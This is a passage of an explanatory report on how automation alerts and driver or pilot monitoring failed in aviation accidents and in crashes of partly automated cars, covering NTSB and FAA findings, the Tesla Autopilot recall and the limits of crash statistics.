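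Asiana acknowledged that its crew had failed to monitor the plane's speed, but said they had received "inadequate" warning that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling it (AINonline, 2014). The low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, which the airline argued was too late for a recovery. American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the behaviour of the automatic throttle, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

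The NTSB accepted the airline's argument only in part. It blamed the crew's management of the descent, their monitoring and their late decision to climb away, and listed the system's complexity, its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, and fatigue as contributing factors. It also recommended a new low-energy alert that takes account of the phase of flight, and a review of the design of the 777's automatic flight system (ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*). Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types" (WGBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014)).

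### A stall warning that rewarded the wrong action

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the Airbus A330 lost some of its protections against stalling. The French accident investigation authority's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) found that the computers had detected conflicting speeds but gave the crew no message about the conflict. They displayed only its consequences, in a list that changed so quickly that reading it took up time and attention.

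The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. No cockpit display showed a wrong speed for more than about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

A voice repeating "stall" sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped and restarted because the designers had made it depend on valid readings of the wing's angle to the air, which the computers reject below a measured speed of 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped.

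The flight director bars were also misleading because they vanished and reappeared several times, which made them look trustworthy whenever they were visible. They may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning had no clear visual counterpart at that point. AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the warning sounded more than 70 times, so too little repetition is unlikely to have been the problem.

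The intermittent warning, the best-known part of this accident, probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA says the warning may have confused the captain, who returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but that it was "doubtless already too late" to recover by then. The crew could still have saved the aircraft earlier, when no message about airspeed appeared and they did not respond to the long first warning. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there, and the BEA also blamed surprise and a breakdown in how they shared the work.

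### A system missing from the manual

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and left it out of the flight manual. MCAS used data from one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wing's angle to the air. On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

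The crew had to interpret several alerts at once. The faulty sensor set off a false stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the displays showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The displays did not show that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because a software error had disabled that alert on aircraft without an optional gauge. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS movements without simulating the other alerts that a failed sensor would produce.

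A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators listed maintenance failures, the accident crew's poor coordination, the design of MCAS and the lack of information about it among the causes of the crash.

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, but this did not solve the problem. The crew switched off the electric trim, but they could not move the trim wheel by hand at high speed and turned the power back on. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and to limit how often and how far it could act.

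### Four failures with conflicting remedies

The table sorts the messages in these accidents. A blank cell means that the fault was not prominent in the accident.

| Accident | Missing | False or misleading | Too weak | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Valve position, water level in the core | Dark light suggested a closed valve | | Over 100 alarms in minutes |
| Royal Majesty | Autopilot alarm for invalid position data | Map showed the ship on its route | One-second chirp, small letters | |
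| Nagoya | Warning that the autopilot was trimming against the crew | | | |
| Air France 447 | Message that the speeds disagreed | Stall warning stopped during the stall | Stall warning by sound alone | Rapidly changing fault list |
| Asiana 214 | Timely alert that speed control had stopped | | Word HOLD among the mode indications | |
| Lion Air 610 | Alert that the angle sensors disagreed, any mention of MCAS | Stall warning from a bad sensor | | Several alerts at once |

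Fixing one alerting fault can make another worse. A designer who adds an alarm for every missing message will eventually overwhelm operators with alarms, as happened at Three Mile Island. On the Air France flight, one message naming the speed fault would have been more useful than the whole list of its consequences, so the designers needed to remove messages as well as add that one. False messages need a different fix. Making the valve light at Three Mile Island brighter would only have made the operators surer that the valve was shut, so the designers needed to have the light report the valve's measured position.

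One fault on Gawron's list is particularly hard to classify because it involved both a false alert and a missing one. In 1996, a thrust reverser deployed on the right engine of a Fokker 100 taking off from São Paulo. Instead of a warning about the reverser, the pilots received a false alert about an automatic system disconnecting.

### Judging a crew after the crash

Readers of an accident report know which signal mattered, but the operators did not know this at the time. The readers' knowledge produces hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 by giving people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war. People who were told a particular outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not told one, even when that outcome was untrue.

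Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgements of other people's work. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had come to harm. The reviewers read identical accounts of the care, but some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. They rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was described as permanent.

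The Royal Majesty report is open to this criticism where it lists the steps the second officer should have taken after each clue. A missing buoy looks much more alarming to someone who knows about the shoal. But the NTSB did not treat every missed clue as negligence. Almost two hours before the grounding, fishermen tried to radio a cruise ship that was in the wrong place. The investigators thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the position the fishermen gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was and the calls did not sound urgent. His failure to respond to the water breaking ahead is harder to excuse.

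Investigators also depend on what survivors remember or admit. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them only about a mile apart. By then the ship had been drifting off course for more than a day. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate comparisons.

An even bigger limitation is that accident reports have no comparison group. If crews missed a mode change in 60% of a set of accidents, but also miss one on 60% of safe flights, missing it does not by itself make an accident more likely. Nobody investigates most safe flights, so how often crews miss mode changes on them is usually unknown.

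Similar events that did not end in disaster are a partial substitute. Gawron describes an Airbus A320 approaching San Diego in 1990 whose pilot set a descent of 3,000 feet a minute instead of an angle of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error after the aircraft had gone well below its proper path. Another A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, and evidence suggests that its crew had made almost the same mistake, setting 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees. The similarity of the errors suggests that the design of the control and display contributed, but design alone did not determine the outcome, since the San Diego crew caught the error in time.

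The BEA made a similar comparison between Air France 447 and earlier flights that had lost reliable speed readings. Those crews had also failed to react to stall warnings as expected, and had tended to consider them false. The BEA concluded that other crews might well ignore the first warning too. This is good evidence against blaming the crash on two unusually poor pilots. It also means that ignoring a brief warning had usually done no harm, so the warning's weakness explains only part of the crash.

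### The FAA's 1996 review and what changed

After the Nagoya crash, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team that included European regulators and NASA looked for a wider pattern across airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), drew on accident reports, research, pilots' confidential incident reports and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft in the study, which suggests that the problem at Nagoya was not limited to one manufacturer.

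The team also found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, so its evidence supports repairing the automation more than removing it. It recommended that investigators find out why crews made errors instead of only citing crew error, which reports named as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents. It also recommended collecting data on errors and incidents before they led to accidents, and reviewing every airliner's autopilot for ways it could put the aircraft in a dangerous state.

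Gawron quotes an analysis from the FAA's work in which lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6% of incident reports, compared with 28% for incorrect settings. According to the analysis, the 6% figure might be an underestimate because people cannot easily report what they are not aware of.

In *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers found that pilots were still confusing modes and making errors in programming flight computers, and that they sometimes relied too much on automation. It also found that pilots regularly prevented trouble by adapting to circumstances, which accident reports rarely capture. Only three accidents on Gawron's list happened after the 1996 review, but much of the list comes from that review, so the small number does not show that such accidents have become rarer.

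Rules for new designs have changed more clearly. Since 2006, US regulations have required that an autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot overrides it, as happened at Nagoya, and that automatic flight systems help keep the speed within a safe range. A 2013 rule requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously to the crew. But aircraft stay in service and production for decades under the rules that applied when regulators first approved them. The 777 in the Asiana crash was a 1995 design, and the 737 MAX, derived from a 1967 aircraft, did not have to meet all the newer requirements for crew alerts. In 2022, the US Congress let Boeing keep the older alerting system in the remaining versions of the MAX, on condition that it improve the data on the wing's angle to the air and give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings.

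## Crash investigations of partly automated cars

Airliners carry recorders built for accident investigators, but after a car crash, investigators depend largely on the driver's account and whatever data the manufacturer chose to store. The most detailed account of a car's messages before a crash is the NTSB's March 2026 report on two crashes in early 2024. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise 1.0 in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph at night. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

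### San Antonio: two reminders in the last half-minute

On 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stationary in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody knows why it had stopped, but its driver, who died, had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver approaching at the Ford's speed of just under 75 mph would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, saw the Honda and changed lanes in time.

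The Ford's driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. The table combines two of the car's records, with distances calculated from its speed.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Attention reminder by sight and sound | 970 m |
| 8 | Second reminder by sight and sound | 270 m |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Driver looks at the touchscreen | 167 m |
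| 3.6 to 3.2 | Driver looks at the road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

He had looked away for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8, before each reminder. As far as the records show, neither reminder escalated, so he presumably looked back both times. The Honda was already in view when the second reminder came. Firm braking, at 7 m/s², would have stopped the car in about 80 metres, which left him 5.6 seconds to notice the Honda and start braking. The reminder apparently got him to look back at the road, but not to keep watching it.

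A quick look may not have been enough at that distance. On a quiet road at night, drivers can tell that a car ahead has stopped mainly because it grows in their view. Its apparent width grows at a rate of about wv/d², where w is its actual width, v the closing speed and d the distance. In the 1990s, Errol Hoffmann and Rudolf Mortimer estimated that people notice this growth at about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide, the growth would have reached that rate when the Ford was 140 metres away, 4.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the Ford's driver had to brake at least 2.4 seconds before impact. In the 1.8 seconds between those points, he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds. Flashing hazard lights might have alerted him earlier, so he may have had more than 1.8 seconds to react.

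The NTSB cites laboratory evidence that such short looks are unreliable when hazards are rare. In a 2022 study by Anna Kosovicheva and colleagues, only 1% of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

BlueCruise's timer reset each time the driver looked at the road. His longest look at the touchscreen in the final five seconds lasted only 1.6 seconds, so the system was never close to giving another reminder. The AttenD algorithm would have classed him as distracted at least 2.3 seconds before impact, even if its buffer had been full at the start of the five-second record. At 2.3 seconds, it was just too late to stop by braking. But the buffer was probably not full, because he had looked away for so long before the second reminder, so AttenD would probably have classed him as distracted earlier.

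Under Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, the driver might have received an alert 8 seconds before impact, at the same time as BlueCruise's own alert. If his glances at the road had restarted the count after the first reminder, the alert might have come only in the last three seconds, or not at all. A system that added up his glances away from the road would therefore have classed his behaviour as distraction, but it might not have prevented the crash.

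The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems too high, because most of the look that caused the first reminder came before those 30 seconds began. The records show that he looked away for about 10 to 13 seconds, though he may have looked away at other times that the car did not record in detail. The camera data contain only five readings a second, so the final 0.2-second look is a single reading.

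The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts. He may have forgotten them in the shock of the crash, or never taken them in. Earlier in the drive, alerts had twice prompted him to hold the wheel, and he had done so within two seconds. The car can verify that a driver is holding the wheel, but its camera can register his eyes as on the road even if he takes in nothing he sees.

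The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise. But it reports only two reminders to watch the road, both in the last half-minute of a record covering about 25 minutes. A demanding navigation task may therefore explain the driver's behaviour at least as well as a habit of neglecting the road, although the record would not show a habit of short looks away.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

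Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman driving a Mach-E at 72 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of a motorway in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help, and the crash killed both him and the man he had stopped for.

The Ford reminded her to watch the road 26 seconds before impact. Three seconds later it recorded that she was looking ahead, and it gave no more reminders. For the final five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her gaze on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from the system's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb around it.

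This picture led the NTSB to run the test in which the system recorded a look at a phone as a look at the road. With no phone, when the driver looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel, the system correctly recorded a look towards the instruments. The phone was probably high enough that the driver looked in almost the same direction to see it as to see the road. The test used a stationary car and a driver three inches taller than the woman, so it recreated her position only roughly.

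The NTSB considers phone use likely, but the test cannot show what she was doing. Her phone records list no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never obtained the phone, so they could not check whether she was using other apps.

Alcohol is at least as important as the phone in explaining this crash. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, although the test could not show how recently. The NTSB listed impairment first in its probable cause statement, and an impaired driver might have missed the stopped cars even without a phone. The crash is therefore strong evidence that the monitoring has a gap, but weak evidence of how much harm that gap does among sober drivers.

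BlueCruise's camera was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate system for detecting drowsiness, but it relies on how the driver steers, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering.

Speed also greatly reduced the time available to react. The speed limit was 45 mph because of roadworks, and the curve and slope of the road restricted the clear view to about 160 metres. At 72 mph, a driver who braked firmly would have had about 2.7 seconds to notice the stopped cars and press the pedal, compared with 6.5 seconds at 45 mph. The real view may have been shorter, because another car swerved around the Elantra just ahead of the Ford. BlueCruise did not slow for the roadworks or require the driver to use Ford's speed-limit feature. Even with that feature on, she could have set a speed of 65 mph.

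The collision alarm came too late to help. The Ford first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of 0, and automatic braking required a level of 5. The Ford requested an alarm only in the last 0.2 seconds, when the cars were about six metres apart.

### Earlier crashes and the warnings before them

The first fatal American crash involving partial automation happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a 2015 Tesla Model S drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed a visual reminder seven times and followed six of those reminders with a chime. The driver then touched the wheel for one to three seconds, which was enough to meet the system's requirement. No collision alarm sounded before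 the impact.

In March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Autopilot had given the driver two visual reminders and one audible reminder to hold the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. It detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not in the last six. He was playing a game on his phone, and the car gave no collision alarm. The system monitored his attention only by measuring force on the wheel, which gave little sign that he was distracted until the car was already leaving its lane.

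Five days before that crash, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had an experimental self-driving system and a paid operator, unlike the Level 2 cars on sale. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. A sound alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

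The operator had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman. A camera filmed the operator, but nothing in the car reminded the operator to watch the road. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision alarm and emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. An alarm when the system first detected the woman would have given the operator several more seconds to react, but sounding one at every uncertain detection would also have produced many false alarms.

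Better-timed attention reminders would not help in every crash. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a driver turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Tesla hit a lorry crossing the road. His hands had not been off the wheel long enough to trigger a reminder. The driver in San Antonio got a reminder eight seconds before impact and still did not see the Honda.

### From steering torque to repeated glances

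The NTSB's advice on driver monitoring has become more specific with each group of crashes:

| Year | Crashes | Advice | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Williston | Find a better measure of engagement than steering torque | Six carmakers |
| 2020 | Mountain View | Develop performance standards for driver monitoring, then require carmakers to meet them | The US road-safety regulator, with SAE International helping to develop the standards |
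| 2026 | San Antonio and Philadelphia | Add up short looks away, distinguish the road from a phone in front of it, and give timely reminders through more than one sense | The regulator and Ford |

Carmakers moved towards monitoring drivers' gaze partly by their own choice, since the 2020 advice did not specify cameras. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. The joint standards never appeared. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest in the work. NHTSA has continued its own research.

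The NTSB also wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. Drivers of the 2022 Mach-E could turn off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, although neither driver in the crashes had done so. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds. The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, and the NTSB cannot enforce them.

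In defending the design, Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and camera data to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it in conditions like these, at high speed and at night. It also said that it weighs the risk of unnecessary braking in line with the rest of the industry. This reasonably explains why the car did not brake, but it also strengthens the case for better driver monitoring, because the driver was the only remaining protection in a situation that Ford knew its sensors handled poorly.

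From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to have better automatic braking, which would work even if the driver ignored every reminder. The cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least start braking at up to about 90 mph. In the NTSB's example, a car travelling at 74 mph that started braking 146 feet from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

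The NTSB doubts that reminders are enough and considers designing automation to keep drivers involved a stronger approach, citing shared steering as one example. BlueCruise already allowed shared steering, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it. A hands-free system gives drivers little reason to share the steering. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because she knows she would get distracted.

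### A crash in which the driver pressed the accelerator

On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to Fortune (2026), the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. His statement alone does not establish that he had stopped paying attention or that the car had failed.

According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. A Tesla executive had already given a similar account, saying that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according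 to Covering Katy, a local news outlet.

The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says the NTSB blamed the driver, not the software. That goes further than the preliminary findings, which describe the driver's action without determining a cause. He may have pressed the accelerator deliberately, mistaken it for the brake or had a medical emergency. His statement that the software was on may also have been honest, since a driver can turn on automation and then override it. The data show that he was giving the car inputs, so classifying this crash as a failure to monitor automation would require further evidence.

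### The openpilot investigation

NHTSA is also looking at automation that owners add to their cars. Comma AI sells devices that run openpilot, the open-source driving software whose takeover records Wang and Zhou studied. Castillo (2026) reports in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* that the agency opened a preliminary investigation on 21 September 2026 into five crashes in which a car fitted with one of these devices ran into a stationary or slow-moving vehicle ahead of it in the same lane. The crashes killed three people and injured eleven. Castillo runs a website for Rivian owners, some of whom use openpilot.

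NHTSA's investigation covers openpilot and three models of Comma device. It was still preliminary in late September, and opening it does not mean that the agency has found a defect. In several of the crashes, the device was switched on or controlling the car. Investigators need to establish which was true in each crash, because a device that is on but not steering or controlling the speed leaves the driver in charge.

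NHTSA also wants to know whether the drivers were running modified versions of openpilot. The software is open source, so anyone can change it, and two owners with the same device may get different attention reminders. The car also has its own displays and alarms, so investigators would need records from both the device and the car to reconstruct what a driver saw and heard.

### What the cars did not record

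In San Antonio, the Ford's main BlueCruise recorder stored nothing about the crash, so investigators can't tell whether the sensors detected the Honda or whether the collision alarm sounded. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but police video shows its hazard lights flashing after the crash. In Philadelphia, the recorder covered only the two seconds before impact, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved and how long the driver could see the Elantra. It recorded the request for a collision alarm, but not whether the alarm sounded.

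The records of attention reminders also do not show where the driver was looking when each reminder came, or whether it came after 5 or 8 seconds. The detailed gaze data cover only the last five seconds, so the NTSB could not determine how long the San Antonio driver had been looking back and forth between the road and the screen. No recorder stored whether Ford's speed-limit feature was on, or what speed limit the car had detected.

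Investigators needed Ford's help to read most of this data, and a special tool to decrypt the gaze records. The NTSB says it could not have established that BlueCruise was on without that help. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

US rules do not require cars to record what partial automation was doing before a crash. A 2024 change extended the required recording of basic data, such as speed, from 5 to 20 seconds but did not add data on automation. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to record the state of their accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require records of when partial automation was available and on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. It also asked for cars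 to notify their manufacturers automatically of serious crashes.

Such records would show whether a reminder came and how quickly the driver looked back, but not what the driver believed the car would do. The NTSB did not interview either Ford driver. It inferred overreliance mainly from their failure to watch the road, which is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. Records from the same drivers' earlier trips, with and without BlueCruise, could help test that inference. If the San Antonio driver looked at the touchscreen just as often when steering by hand, overreliance on BlueCruise would be a much weaker explanation for his crash.

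## Crash statistics, the Autopilot recall and product ratings

Recommendations for better attention reminders are based on the assumption that they would prevent crashes. The direct way to test this is to compare crash rates for similar cars with better and worse reminders. Tesla created a natural experiment close to this in December 2023, when it recalled just over two million American cars and changed their reminders through a software update. Researchers could compare crashes with and without the change, but almost three years later, nobody appears to have published that comparison.

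### The crashes behind the recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because of eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It went on to review 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 were of three types:

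| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, usually on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver's steering had switched off lane centring, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the crashes into something ahead, those for which there was enough data. The time was at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 10 seconds or more in 19, and less than 2 seconds in only eight. In the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had been ignoring the road first braked about 2 seconds after a takeover request, so 5 seconds should usually be enough for an attentive driver at least to slow down.

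In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. The sample leaves out drivers who noticed a stopped car and braked in time to avoid a crash, and people who hit a stopped car while driving by hand have usually braked late too, so the figure does not measure how inattentive Autopilot makes people. The stronger finding is that the drivers who crashed had met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were engaged. The reminders may have helped on other trips, but they had not kept these drivers ready to act.

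The 111 crashes after a switch-off are some of the best evidence that mode confusion causes real crashes. The driver's steering had switched off lane centring, but cruise control kept running. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of those happened less than 5 seconds after the switch-off. But the agency only inferred from the cars' data that drivers hadn't realised they had switched off lane centring. Some may have known they had to steer but been distracted.

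Reminders would probably have made less difference on slippery roads, because the cars generally left their lane almost as soon as lane centring stopped working. Stopping drivers from using Autopilot in such conditions might work better.

NHTSA also tested other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with automation that encouraged drivers to trust it. It did not base this on each company's reported crash count. Tesla's cars can report some crashes automatically, whereas most of the other companies NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report them.

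### What Tesla changed

The recall had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that lane centring has stopped | An optional setting makes steering by the driver switch off cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights |
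| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore reminders | One-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Reminders are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

The optional setting addresses mode confusion most directly. It removes the state in which the car holds its speed but no longer steers, and the driver can feel the car slow down without looking at an icon. But the setting was off by default in cars already on the road, so the drivers most likely to misunderstand the system had to find it in a menu first. They could also turn it off, even while driving.

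Suspensions last longer than the earlier lockouts, which ended with the trip. A week without Autopilot might have been a stronger deterrent for the driver who had 12 lockouts in the study by Mueller and colleagues. But a suspension does nothing about a first lapse, or about a driver who always nudges the wheel in time.

In its recall report, Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. But it said it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and had agreed to the recall to resolve NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion, but the two agreed only that the controls might be insufficient. Tesla's agreement to the recall is not evidence that it thought the reminders had caused crashes.

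### An inquiry without a published result

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, which included 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine of those cars hit something ahead, six lost grip and five crashed after the driver's steering switched off lane centring.

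NHTSA's testers also compared cars with the old and new software and found no difference in when the warnings began. However, they had covered the cabin camera, which would prevent the car from using the driver's gaze. The test therefore suggests that the update did not make the reminders that depend on the steering wheel start earlier, which matters for anyone who covers the camera. It doesn't show whether drivers got earlier reminders when the camera could see them.

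The available crash counts don't show whether the recall worked. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had identified 216 crashes of the three types, or about 18 a month. A preliminary count for the four and a half months after the recall began was 20 crashes, or between four and five a month. This drop of about three-quarters doesn't establish that the recall succeeded, because the later count included only cars that already had the update, which Tesla sent out in stages. The 20 crashes don't show that the recall failed either, because even very good reminders would not prevent every crash.

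For a proper comparison, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on. In May 2024 it asked Tesla for this mileage by month from January 2021 until the recall, then by week for cars with and without the update. It also asked for the number of reminders to hold the wheel and the number of cars using the optional setting.

There were 216 crashes in the year before the recall, which is probably enough for a useful comparison with the year after. If mileage were the same in both years, the comparison would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in crashes, but would be much less likely to detect a 10% fall.

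Even with mileage data, other changes would complicate the comparison. Tesla released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, so a fall in those crashes might not be due to the reminders. Some drivers may also have used Autopilot less because the new reminders annoyed them, or switched to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Either would reduce the number of Autopilot crashes without making Autopilot safer per mile. The fairest test would be the number of crashes into something ahead per Autopilot mile.

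As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or published a before-and-after result. Cars without the update can no longer provide much of a comparison group. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.1% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2025 and 98.8% by January 2026. The most useful data are from the first weeks and months of the rollout, when similar cars with the old and new software were on the same roads in the same weather.

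### Why federal crash reports give no rate

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, Tesla filed 135 such reports in March 2026 and 236 in July, the most it has filed for any month. This 75% rise would leave the crash rate unchanged if Tesla owners also drove 75% further with the systems on.

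Nobody outside a company can check its crash rate, because manufacturers don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them with the automation on. NHTSA has described the crash reports as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare companies. They work reasonably well as a warning, since a cluster of similar crashes can justify an investigation even when the rate is unknown.

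The counts are also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla receives automatic data mostly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. The data may also fail to reach Tesla because the car has no mobile signal or the crash destroys its antenna. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's automatic system had missed. Most rivals probably miss even more, so a company that collects better data can look more dangerous than one that relies on customer complaints.

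Reported crashes are not always caused by the automation or an inattentive driver. Another vehicle was at fault in 165 of the 956 Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

Redactions remove much of the information that could help sort these cases. In two reports on fatal crashes, Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was on a road suitable for the system, as Popa (2026) describes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Lambert found the same three fields blacked out in four reports on fatal crashes in July 2026. Tesla treats these details as confidential business information. The software version matters most for judging reminders, because without it an outsider can't tell which reminders the driver would have received.

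### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla does have the mileage, and its executives have used it to argue that FSD is much safer than human driving. Their claims include "10x safer" and a chart showing "85% less crashes". In June 2026, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, objected to the method in a letter published by Markey's office (2026), drawing largely on a Reuters investigation.

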